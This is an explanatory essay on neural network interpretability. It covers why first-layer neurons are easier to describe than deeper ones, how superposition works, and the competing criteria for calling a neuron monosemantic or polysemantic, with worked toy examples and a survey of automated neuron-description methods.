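# Describing what neurons do beyond the first layer of a neural network

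## Why is a first-layer neuron easier to describe than a later one?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, which consist largely of small units called neurons. Each neuron receives a list of numbers and outputs a single number, its activation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often start by asking what a given neuron responds to. In a network that classifies photographs, a neuron might respond to a vertical edge, a patch of fur or the front of a car.

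The formula for a neuron is short. If x is the list of numbers the neuron receives, its activation is

a = f(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x. The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. Adding a constant b, the bias, gives the pre-activation. The function f is nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a straight line. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and the bias. After that, only x changes from one input to the next.

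*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through an example without a bias. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer receives the same inputs but has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is about −3.02, which ReLU turns into zero, so this neuron is inactive on this input.

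### Weights on pixels

In the first layer, x is the input itself. For an image, x holds the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel, so every weight belongs to a known colour at a known spot. A large positive weight on red in the top left corner means that more red there raises the activation. The weights have the same layout as an image, so researchers can display them as one. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) observes that they do this routinely for the first layer but rarely for any other.

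Most of the networks in this line of research are convolutional. A neuron in such a network receives only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position. (Some researchers keep the word "neuron" for the unit at one position. Here it means the whole filter.)

Printed as pictures, first-layer filters look much alike from one network to the next. Many show light and dark stripes at some angle. These are Gabor filters, which respond to edges. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls it widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn them in the first layer. Most of the other pictures show one colour against its near opposite, such as blue against yellow, and their neurons respond to colour contrast. The first-layer filters of InceptionV1, the Google image classifier that this work mainly studies, are messier than most, but they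 still fall mainly into these two groups.

The picture of a first-layer neuron's weights also shows which input activates the neuron most, if we treat inputs as vectors and compare only those of the same length. The sum w·x is largest when x points in the same direction as w, so the best input is a copy of the weights, scaled up or down. There is no such formula for later layers. Feucht and Bau describe a method that Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. This search also produces an image, but quite different images might activate the neuron just as strongly.

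### Weights on other neurons

Write h for the list of activations that the first layer produces. A neuron in the second layer computes

a = f(v·h + c)

with its own weights v and its own bias c. The arithmetic is the same. But each weight now attaches to a first-layer neuron instead of a pixel. If the weight on neuron 31 is 0.8, then the second-layer neuron's activation tends to rise when neuron 31 is active, and this is no help to anyone who does not yet know what neuron 31 responds to.

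In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, Olah writes, "Weights in the first layer are contextualized automatically," but adds that for the other layers we need to understand the neurons. Voss and colleagues compare this task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Every instruction is visible, but the registers that hold the values have no names, so somebody has to work out what each one stores before the instructions make sense. Similarly, we can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network, but it is hard to work out what they represent.

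Olah's slides give some idea of how much labour this takes. Of roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, the team reckoned that it understood about 3,000 quite well, while in the early layers it had covered about 80%. These are the team's own judgements, and part of the gap may reflect where it spent its time, since it began with the early layers. Still, the figures fit a difficulty that builds up with depth. Once the first layer has labels, the second layer's weights become readable, and so on upwards, but each step needs the one before it. (How researchers read such weights in practice is a subject of its own.)

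There is a tempting shortcut. If the second-layer neuron depends on first-layer neurons, and those depend on pixels, why not multiply the two sets of weights together and describe the second-layer neuron by pixels directly? Without the function f this would work perfectly. The pre-activation would be

v₁(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂(w₂·x + b₂) + … + c = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …)·x + a constant

which has one weight per pixel again, exactly like a first-layer neuron. Stacking linear layers gains nothing, because any number of them collapses into one. The nonlinear function prevents the collapse. Under ReLU, a first-layer neuron passes on its weighted sum for some images and passes on zero for others, so no single set of pixel weights can stand in for it.

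A case with two pixels shows how badly the shortcut can go wrong. Let p and q be their brightness, and take two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron:

A = ReLU(p − q)
B = ReLU(q − p)
C = ReLU(A + B)

Neuron A is active when the first pixel, p, is brighter than the second, q, and neuron B is active when q is brighter. C is active when either A or B is, so it is active whenever the two pixels differ. Multiplying the weights along each path to C gives +1 for p and −1 for q through A, and −1 for p and +1 for q through B. The total for each pixel is zero, which wrongly suggests that C depends on neither, when in fact the two pixels determine it completely.

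InceptionV1 has neurons of this sort in its second layer. They respond to an edge at a certain angle whichever side of it is dark, and they get this tolerance from pairs of first-layer filters that are negatives of each other. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in a later layer, in boundary detectors that respond where a finely textured region meets a smooth one, no matter which side has the fine texture. These detectors take input from neurons that each respond to one of the two arrangements. Fine-texture neurons two layers back strongly raise or lower the detectors' activation, depending on the context. But when the researchers multiplied the weights of the successive layers together, the two arrangements cancelled out, and the fine-texture neurons appeared to have no effect.

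### The first layer of a language model

The meaning of "first layer" is less clear in language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replace each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. From then on, the transformer keeps one list of numbers for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. Every part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream always holds the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

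Each layer has two parts, attention followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several heads brings information from the current and earlier tokens to the current position, in proportions that depend on the text. The MLP block contains the neurons and processes each position separately. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) write each neuron in the form given above, as a nonlinear function of the weights times the current contents of the stream, plus a bias. A second set of weights then carries the activations back into the stream.

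By the time the first neurons receive any input, attention has already mixed in information from other tokens. Their weights are also harder to interpret. Whereas a weight in an image network attaches to a pixel or a neuron, a weight in an MLP block attaches to one coordinate of the residual stream, and single coordinates have no special meaning there. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream, and rotated all the matrices that interact with it to match, the model would behave identically.

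To get back to something known, they follow the arithmetic from the tokens forward. For a model with a single layer, leaving out biases and a rescaling step, the pre-activation of an MLP neuron comes to

s(current token) + the sum, over all heads and all tokens so far, of (attention to that token) × s_head(that token)

Multiplying the neuron's weights by a token's embedding gives a score, s, which is fixed for each token in the model's vocabulary. Each attention head has its own table of scores, s_head, for the tokens it attends to. The neuron's weights can therefore still be related to known inputs, but there is one table for the current token and another for every head, and the attention proportions change from text to text.

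Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows how much this matters in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Six attention heads in its first layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text, and where that attention goes depends only weakly on which tokens the text contains. Gibson therefore approximated their combined effect on a neuron as a weighted sum in which every surrounding token contributes a fixed amount. Using the model's weights, and one sample text to set the scale, Gibson found hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of a passage. One of them, neuron 704, separates Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "colour", "Labour" and "BBC" contribute positively to it, and "color", "center" and "baseball" contribute negatively. Gibson fixed the current token as "the", which is the same in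 both varieties, so the difference comes entirely from the surrounding words.

The approximation is fairly accurate. Over 1,000 web texts, the estimated contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true ones across these neurons. It was less accurate on text with an unusual share of very common words. For example, the estimates on the Bible were consistently too low for a neuron that responds to religious writing. The test also covers only the six heads' contributions, not the neuron's full activation. Gibson studied only GPT-2 Small in depth, and considers models that use rotary embeddings, a popular alternative way to encode word order, much harder to analyse this way.

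The expansion into tokens fails outright for the second MLP block because the first block's neurons lie between it and the tokens. Their nonlinear function, usually a smooth relative of ReLU in models of this generation, prevents the multiplication just as it does in an image network. Elhage and colleagues write that the approach gets harder with depth, since you have to work out how one MLP layer affects the next. This matched their experience in 2021, when they found that neurons about 5% of the way through a model often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings, but struggled even to form hypotheses about the rest.

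### Words for what a neuron responds to

An input feature is a property of the data that the network receives, such as an edge in an image or the language of a text. This definition is loose and has proved hard to tighten. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting every function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a network has learned but people don't understand. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network, but admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

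A neuron is monosemantic if it appears to respond to only one concept, and polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated concepts. The polysemantic neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it was responding to some hidden resemblance between cat faces and cars by looking at images generated to excite the neuron, which contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each recognisable.

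Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends a lot on how finely one divides up concepts. In an example from Dravid and colleagues, a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" and polysemantic if the concepts are species. Researchers also use competing criteria for the term, which *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) sets out.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A layer of n neurons has n dimensions, so it has only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the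 corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes little interference if features rarely occur together.

This would account for many polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The terms are not interchangeable, because "polysemantic" describes what a neuron responds to, while "superposition" describes how a layer stores its features.

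"Monosemantic" and "polysemantic" are both input-based descriptions, which describe a neuron by the network inputs that activate it. This is natural for an edge filter in the first layer, because its weights form a picture of the edge. A neuron ten layers up receives only the results of earlier computation, not pixels or tokens. An upstream explanation would describe it by the neurons in earlier layers whose output reaches it and the activations it receives from them. Do "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" still have a definite meaning for such a neuron, or does the upstream explanation describe it better?

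## Do "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" still apply in deeper layers?

A neuron is called monosemantic if it represents one concept and polysemantic if it represents several. Both labels therefore depend on what qualifies as a concept and on how a neuron must relate to a concept to count as representing it. Researchers differ on both points. This matters little in the first layer, because anyone who doubts the label "vertical edge" can look at a picture of the neuron's weights. A neuron ten layers up has no such picture, so the definitions matter more.

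### Three senses of "feature"

In practice researchers usually count features, but the word "feature" is ambiguous. In *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates three uses of it. It can mean an attribute of the input, such as being in English, a pattern of activity across neurons by which the network represents that attribute, or a unit produced by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units from a much larger set. Researchers hope that these units match the patterns the original network uses, but calling them "features" assumes that they do. Smith prefers to call them "SAE latents".

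For a concept such as number, we can ask whether a network represents it, in which layer and with how many dimensions, and whether a particular SAE has a latent that picks it out. Smith argues that a yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

"Monosemantic" and "polysemantic" normally refer to how many attributes of the input a neuron responds to, while "superposition" refers to how many patterns of activity a network has. These numbers can differ because a network may have a pattern for something that nobody would recognise as an attribute of the input.

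*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. It calls a neuron polysemantic if the neuron is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour in connection with both. These definitions don't depend on human vocabulary, but someone who looks through the images that activate a neuron can still count only the concepts they recognise.

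### Five criteria

Even with an agreed list of concepts, researchers would still disagree about when a neuron stands for one of them. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, finds five criteria in use. A unit may count as monosemantic because

- it is active on a coherent set of inputs,
- it reliably detects a particular concept,
- a short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour,
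- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or
- it does not break down into smaller components.

The same unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and recent papers use different ones. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses reliable detection, calling a unit monosemantic if its activation reliably accompanies one specific pattern of meaning. For image networks, Dravid and colleagues use coherence. They give GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activate a neuron most and have it judge whether a single visual feature explains them all. The result depends partly on the number of images. When the researchers varied that number from 2 to 50, fewer neurons passed as it increased, and the share that passed began to level off only at around 20.

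*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a description of a unit predicts its activation. An explainer describes what the unit represents, and a judge uses the description to sort unseen examples into low, medium and high activation. If the judge does better than an uninformed baseline, the description has some predictive value. The paper treats this as evidence that the unit is monosemantic, but not as proof.

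*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* generalises this caution. It argues that some of the five criteria provide only inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, while others describe qualities that make a unit easier for people to understand. Having a short description fits most naturally in the second group. Only two criteria are constitutive, meaning that they define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and breaking it down further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

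On this account, a set of wheel pictures can support the claim that a neuron is monosemantic but cannot prove it, because both criteria that define the term concern the computation. The label is still not absolute, because someone has to choose how fine-grained the description should be.

### A network with three inputs

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the criteria pull apart. It receives three inputs, each 0 or 1. The input x₁ is 1 if a picture contains a wheel, x₂ is 1 if it contains fur, and x₃ is 1 if it contains a clock. There are two neurons in the first layer and one in the second:

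h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃)
g = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

Neuron h₁ is active for wheels and for fur, and neuron h₂ is active for wheels and for clocks. The two things in each pair have no obvious connection, so both neurons are polysemantic.

Suppose a researcher tests g by switching on one input at a time. A wheel activates both first-layer neurons, so g = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. Fur activates only h₁, so g = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. A clock activates only h₂, so g is again 0. In this test, g looks like a clean wheel detector, even though it is built from two neurons that each respond to more than one input.

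A published score leads to the same conclusion. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) also switches on one feature at a time, then divides the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all the features. For g, the score is 1/(1 + 0 + 0) = 1, the highest possible. For h₁ it is 1/(1 + 1 + 0) = 1/2, and h₂ gets the same score. The paper generally calls a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, a cut-off it describes as arbitrary.

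But a picture can contain several things at once, which makes eight cases in all:

| Wheel | Fur | Clock | h₁ | h₂ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A picture with fur and a clock but no wheel gives g a value of 1, the same as a wheel alone, so the label "wheel detector" is wrong for that picture. How often the label is wrong depends on the mix of pictures. If all eight combinations of wheel, fur and clock are equally common, one in five of the pictures that activate g has no wheel. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, the share is about one in a hundred. A researcher who looks only at the strongest activations will never find the exception, however common it is, because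 every picture that brings g to 2 or 3 contains a wheel.

Different weights for g would not help, because h₁ and h₂ have the same values for fur with a clock as for a wheel alone. Any neuron that receives only these two numbers gives the same output for both pictures. This interference comes from superposition, since the first layer stores three features in two neurons.

The upstream explanation of g is that it is active when h₁ and h₂ sum to more than 1. This holds in all eight cases because it restates the formula for g. It is little help to someone who wants to know which pictures activate g but doesn't know what h₁ and h₂ respond to.

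Depth is not really to blame in this example. The inputs are never negative, so the ReLU in the first layer never changes anything, and we can multiply the layers together after all:

g = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)

A first-layer neuron with these weights would have misled the researcher in the same way, because the problem comes from the threshold. With nothing in the picture, the pre-activation of g is −1. Fur or a clock alone raises it to 0, which isn't enough to activate g, but together they raise it to 1. Someone who had recorded pre-activations would have expected this. Beyond the first layer of any realistic network, though, the researcher no longer has a formula in terms of the inputs that shows at a glance that fur and clocks matter.

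### A neuron for cars and dogs

Now consider a neuron that adds a car signal to a dog signal:

k = ReLU(c + d)

Here c and d are the activations of two upstream neurons, one active only for cars and the other only for dogs. Neuron k has two unrelated meanings in terms of inputs, but a single rule in terms of upstream activations, since it is active whenever c + d is above zero. The five criteria give mixed results for both g and k.

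| Criterion | g | k |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | Yes, until fur and a clock occur together | No |
| Reliable detection | Never misses a wheel, but gives false alarms for fur with a clock | Never misses a car, but is also active for dogs |
| Short description | "Wheel" has an exception; "wheel, or fur with a clock" has none | "Car or dog" has no exceptions |
| Single causal role | Depends on later layers | Depends on later layers |
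| No useful further split | Yes, if fur and clocks never meet | Depends on what the explanation is for |

Oddly, the short-description criterion favours k, the neuron that most people would call polysemantic. Three words cover everything it does.

Under the causal criterion, k can count as monosemantic or polysemantic, depending on how the rest of the network uses it. Suppose the rest of the network uses k only as a sign that a photograph was taken outdoors. Then it makes no difference to the network whether a car or a dog activated k, and k could well correspond to a single variable. Suppose instead that one later neuron combines k with a metal signal to recognise cars, and another combines it with a fur signal to recognise dogs. Then the network uses k for two different purposes. In both cases, k has the same formula and the same pictures activate it.

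Splitting a description of k into separate cases for cars and dogs improves it as a description of which pictures activate k, but not of how k's value is computed, because c + d already describes that computation completely.

InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing. Olah and colleagues found that the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately over several layers and then combines them. The two pathways also inhibit each other, but if we ignore this inhibition, the last step is ReLU(left + right), which has the same form as k. Olah and colleagues call neurons that respond to several different cases multifaceted, and describe polysemantic neurons as a special case of these.

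So the arithmetic doesn't distinguish a dog-head neuron from a car-and-dog neuron. The difference is that left-facing and right-facing dog heads are related, while cars and dogs aren't. This is a fact about the world, or perhaps about how people divide it up. An upstream explanation that gave only the formula would leave out this difference, which the term "polysemantic" at least marks.

### The case for keeping the labels

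The simplest argument for using the same labels at every depth is that every neuron is a function of the network's input. If F is the function the network computes up to and including a given neuron, then that neuron's activation on input x is F(x), and we can ask which inputs make it large. Olah and colleagues likewise define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number that the input determines, and their definition does not refer to layers. They call a feature pure if it responds to only one latent variable, such as the presence of a dog.

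Their work on curve detectors, which lie several layers up in InceptionV1, shows that this can succeed in practice. They give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of which use only inputs. Images generated to excite the neurons contain curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. Artificial curves activate them at the expected angles, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly. As a photograph gradually rotates, one detector becomes inactive and the detector for the next angle becomes active. The other three arguments draw on the weights from earlier neurons, how later neurons use the curve detectors, and a handmade set of weights that largely reproduces their behaviour.

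Someone could have reached the label "curve detector" from the four input tests alone. For higher-level neurons, such as the dog-head ones, Olah and colleagues found some of the input tests laborious, but the arguments from weights were still easy to apply.

They also noted that the tests do not fully rule out some other trigger for the curve detectors, and show only that any such trigger must be rare or weak. The tests would miss fur with a clock on both counts, since it may be rare and it never brings g above 1. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found neurons in language models, mostly in middle layers, that seemed to respond only to a single property of the text, such as being Python code. It also cautioned that the methods of the time could not support conclusive statements about monosemanticity.

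The argument from F(x) correctly shows that the question "which inputs activate this neuron?" has an answer at any depth. But the answer may be long, and we may not be able to find it. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, and testing the features one at a time covers only thirty of those. The argument also leaves open which concepts the answer should use, and most of the dispute is about that.

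### Which concepts?

Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which many researchers treat as the same thing. Superposition implies polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, a layer might have no more features than neurons, with every feature at right angles to the others, but if the features did not line up with individual neurons, each neuron would respond to a mixture of them.

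Another of Chan's cases is a network that multiplies two numbers. ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly, but they can get there through squares, because

x·y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A layer of ReLU neurons can approximate each square with a series of straight segments, and one of these neurons might compute ReLU(x + y − 1). A researcher who varies x and y separately will find that the neuron responds when either is large, and may conclude that it is polysemantic, while one who thinks in terms of x + y will see that it responds to one quantity. There is no superposition here, since the problem has only two dimensions.

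Chan thinks this explains some seemingly polysemantic neurons, but concedes that it does not explain the clearer cases in language models, where the meanings are unrelated. Chan also had no concrete demonstration from a real model.

Researchers can choose the wrong concepts even for a tiny network. One well-known toy model is a small network that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. Chan at one point proposed that it used the method of squares, which relies on the quantities x + y and x − y. Chan and others later found that its neurons were approximating a trigonometric integral instead. Those quantities were the wrong ones, even though the researchers had access to every weight and could run the network on every possible input.

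A commenter on Chan's post suggested that a direction might look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the concept it represents. For example, a researcher who hasn't studied much thermodynamics might examine a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its activation rises when the system gets warmer, and also when two gases that were kept apart are allowed to mix. Seeing no connection, the researcher would label it "polysemantic", though a physicist would recognise one quantity. Chan replied that we derive entropy to model the environment better, rather than observing it directly. This makes the example especially relevant to deeper layers, because their role is to derive new quantities from observed ones.

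Chan has since illustrated the problem with a network that classifies pictures as red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs or blue cubes. One layer might represent colour and shape, which the next layer combines into an answer. It would be just as accurate to say that the same layer represents four kinds of object or, if there are only twenty pictures, that it represents twenty pictures.

Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic or polysemantic depends on the concepts used to describe it. A neuron that is active for anything red has one meaning if the concepts are colours and shapes, but two if they are kinds of object, since it responds to both red eggs and red cubes. A neuron that is active only for red cubes responds to one kind of object, but describing it takes two properties. Chan suspects that SAEs may shift from properties to kinds of object to individual pictures as researchers make them wider.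 When an argument about features becomes confused, Chan advises asking what the network computes and which components would appear in a compact description of that computation, given the purpose at hand. This is close to asking for an upstream explanation, though "the purpose at hand" leaves the explainer some freedom.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured how much the choice of what counts as a concept matters in one case in real models. A neuron that is active for both a river bank and a savings bank looks polysemantic if concepts are meanings, but if a word form can also be a concept, the neuron may simply respond to "bank". The study took 407 words with more than one meaning and compared neuron activations across pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the same word with different meanings, and others used different words with the same meaning.

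Ait Hou and Hwa tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and in all of them a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity of the activations was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. They divide this gap by the difference in overlap between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the earliest layers to 0.29 in the last, so word form matters less with depth but still has an effect in the last layer.

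This does not mean that most polysemantic neurons are word detectors. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word forms in GPT-2, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons lost the polysemantic label in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider these low estimates because the correction covered only the 50 clearest word-form neurons for each word.

Even an automated judgement depends on a choice of concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) sorts the image patches that activate a neuron into clusters. Most of the neurons it could break down this way had two or three clusters. It then scores how different the clusters are in meaning using CLIP, a model that relates images to text. After scoring 200 neurons with two different CLIP text encoders, the paper concluded that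 how distinct the meanings are depends on the concepts of the language model that does the scoring.

Because of difficulties like these, Dravid and colleagues don't treat "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" as fixed formal definitions, and use them only to compare groups of neurons that they have measured in the same way. This seems right. A claim that one kind of neuron passes a test more often than another can be true and informative even if nobody can say what passing means for a single neuron. Calling a neuron in layer 20 "polysemantic" is much less informative unless we also specify the inputs, the list of concepts and the criterion.

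### One general concept or several?

Another view is that "polysemantic" is often the wrong word, because the neuron has a single meaning that is more general than the observer expected.

The argument starts from ordinary language. Persian has a word, *tarouf*, that English can only describe with a string of other words, and each of those English words might seem to a Persian speaker to have several meanings. Likewise, "gate" covers gates for people and gates for vehicles. The word would look polysemantic to people whose culture treated these as different things, but English speakers easily see a single concept.

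Neurons might similarly represent basic concepts that the network combines into more specific ones. The Golden Gate Bridge could be a combination of "suspension bridge", "San Francisco", "orange" and "steel". The neuron for "orange" would then be active for the bridge, carrots and traffic cones, and anyone who looked at its top examples without noticing the colour would think they were unrelated. On this view, the neuron is one component of many composite concepts, and "compositional" describes it better than "polysemantic".

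One proponent of this view looked through neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, and found hardly any with truly unrelated meanings. Typical neurons responded to abstract but unified themes, such as the closing remarks of a sales email or fears like those about 5G. The closest to an exception was a neuron that responded to both erotic stories and cooking instructions, but the proponent saw pleasure as a common theme.

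This is informal evidence from one person's browsing, and the last example shows a weakness in the argument, since one can find a theme for almost any two things. Cars and dogs, for example, are both found in driveways. A theme is worth taking seriously if it predicts cases that weren't used to come up with it. If that neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to pleasure, a description of a hot bath should activate it. If such descriptions leave it inactive, the theme only summarises the original examples.

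The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, does badly on this sort of test because the images generated to excite it showed nothing that cats and cars have in common. Chan's concession applies here too. Unfamiliar or compositional concepts can explain why a neuron seems polysemantic when its meanings look somewhat related, but they are much less convincing when its meanings have nothing in common. Superposition remains the better explanation for neurons of that second kind.

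### Doubts about the ideal

Both labels are based on an ideal, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues described in *Toy Models of Superposition* as an image classifier in which each neuron is active only for one specific visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Real networks fall short of this ideal, and one response is to look for directions in a layer's activations that come closer to it than the neurons do. Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) questions whether the ideal is a good guide. Smith uses "strong feature hypothesis" to mean that a network's entire computation can be reduced to such directions, each of which represents a feature that people can understand in isolation. Smith accepts the weaker claim that many directions represent simple features, and considers the evidence for it substantial.

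The terms are hard to apply partly because it is unclear what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler or more complex than "dog". Smith accepts that one unit can be more monosemantic than another, but doubts that the world divides naturally into basic concepts that a network could represent with one unit each.

A more serious problem for deeper neurons is that some variables may have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. The counter has a single, well-defined job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and someone who could see only those would find it very hard to work out what the counter was. If a neural network contains such a variable, a neuron that holds it would satisfy the causal criterion perfectly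 but do very badly on every test that uses inputs. Smith does not identify such a variable in a real network, but would be somewhat surprised if every internal variable could be interpreted in terms of inputs and outputs.

Meaning may also vary with context. Smith studied how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses, and found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of these latents appeared to have a more specific role in the texts that activated them most. A label based on those texts would have missed what the latents did in relative clauses.

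Smith also suggests that circuits, the small sets of units and connections behind a particular behaviour, may be more fundamental than features. Researchers tend to identify features first and then ask how circuits link them. But a network could follow the rule for how a knight moves in chess through overlapping circuits, without any unit that stands for the rule. On this view, features are a by-product that circuits sometimes produce.

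Suppose a network does have a unit that is active only for Arabic text. It passes the tests of coherence, reliable detection and short description. Smith argues that saying the network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" mostly postpones the explanation of how it does so. The unit might depend only on upstream units that respond to Arabic letters, or it might also depend on units that respond to grammar. These very different mechanisms would get the same label on a test set of Arabic and English. Telling them apart would take something like a page of Persian, which uses largely the same letters.

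## How well do descriptions based on inputs work at different depths?

Researchers usually describe a deeper neuron by running many images or texts through the network and looking at the ones that activate the neuron most. Whatever these have in common becomes the description. Writing these descriptions by hand is slow, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so since 2023 researchers have used other language models to do much of the work.

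### The explain-and-simulate procedure

The standard version comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run many short texts through the network, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the texts where it is highest.
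2. Show these texts to an explainer, a language model that proposes a short description.
3. Give the description to a simulator, another language model, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some test texts without seeing the true values.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

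The test texts usually include both random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. Most neurons are rarely active, so random texts alone would contain few activations to predict. But without any random texts, a description as vague as "words in a sentence" would not be penalized.

Even in a late layer, a neuron can respond to little more than a pair of letters. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from one of the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The texts that activated the neuron most strongly included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report and passages in Russian and Italian. Of the explainer's five proposed descriptions, "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The highest-scoring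 description, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments that included "stab", "LAB" and "CAB".

### From GPT-2 XL to Llama

OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the study that the vast majority of these first descriptions scored badly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), reports that the scores fell with depth.

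Some of the successes were more interesting than the average suggests. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists a neuron that is active for "had" only in hypothetical contexts, and another that responds when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5.

Low scores for neuron descriptions could mean that the explainer was too weak or that neurons were the wrong thing to explain. The OpenAI team looked for directions in layer 10, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons, and adjusted each direction to make it easier to explain. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that GPT-4 could describe a unit well if the unit was describable. However, the directions were optimised for the same score used to evaluate them, so some of the improvement was to be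 expected.

A high score did not guarantee a good description either. When other researchers tested descriptions of the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scoring, they found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. About a third of the activations that the descriptions predicted did not occur, and the descriptions missed half of the activations that occurred.

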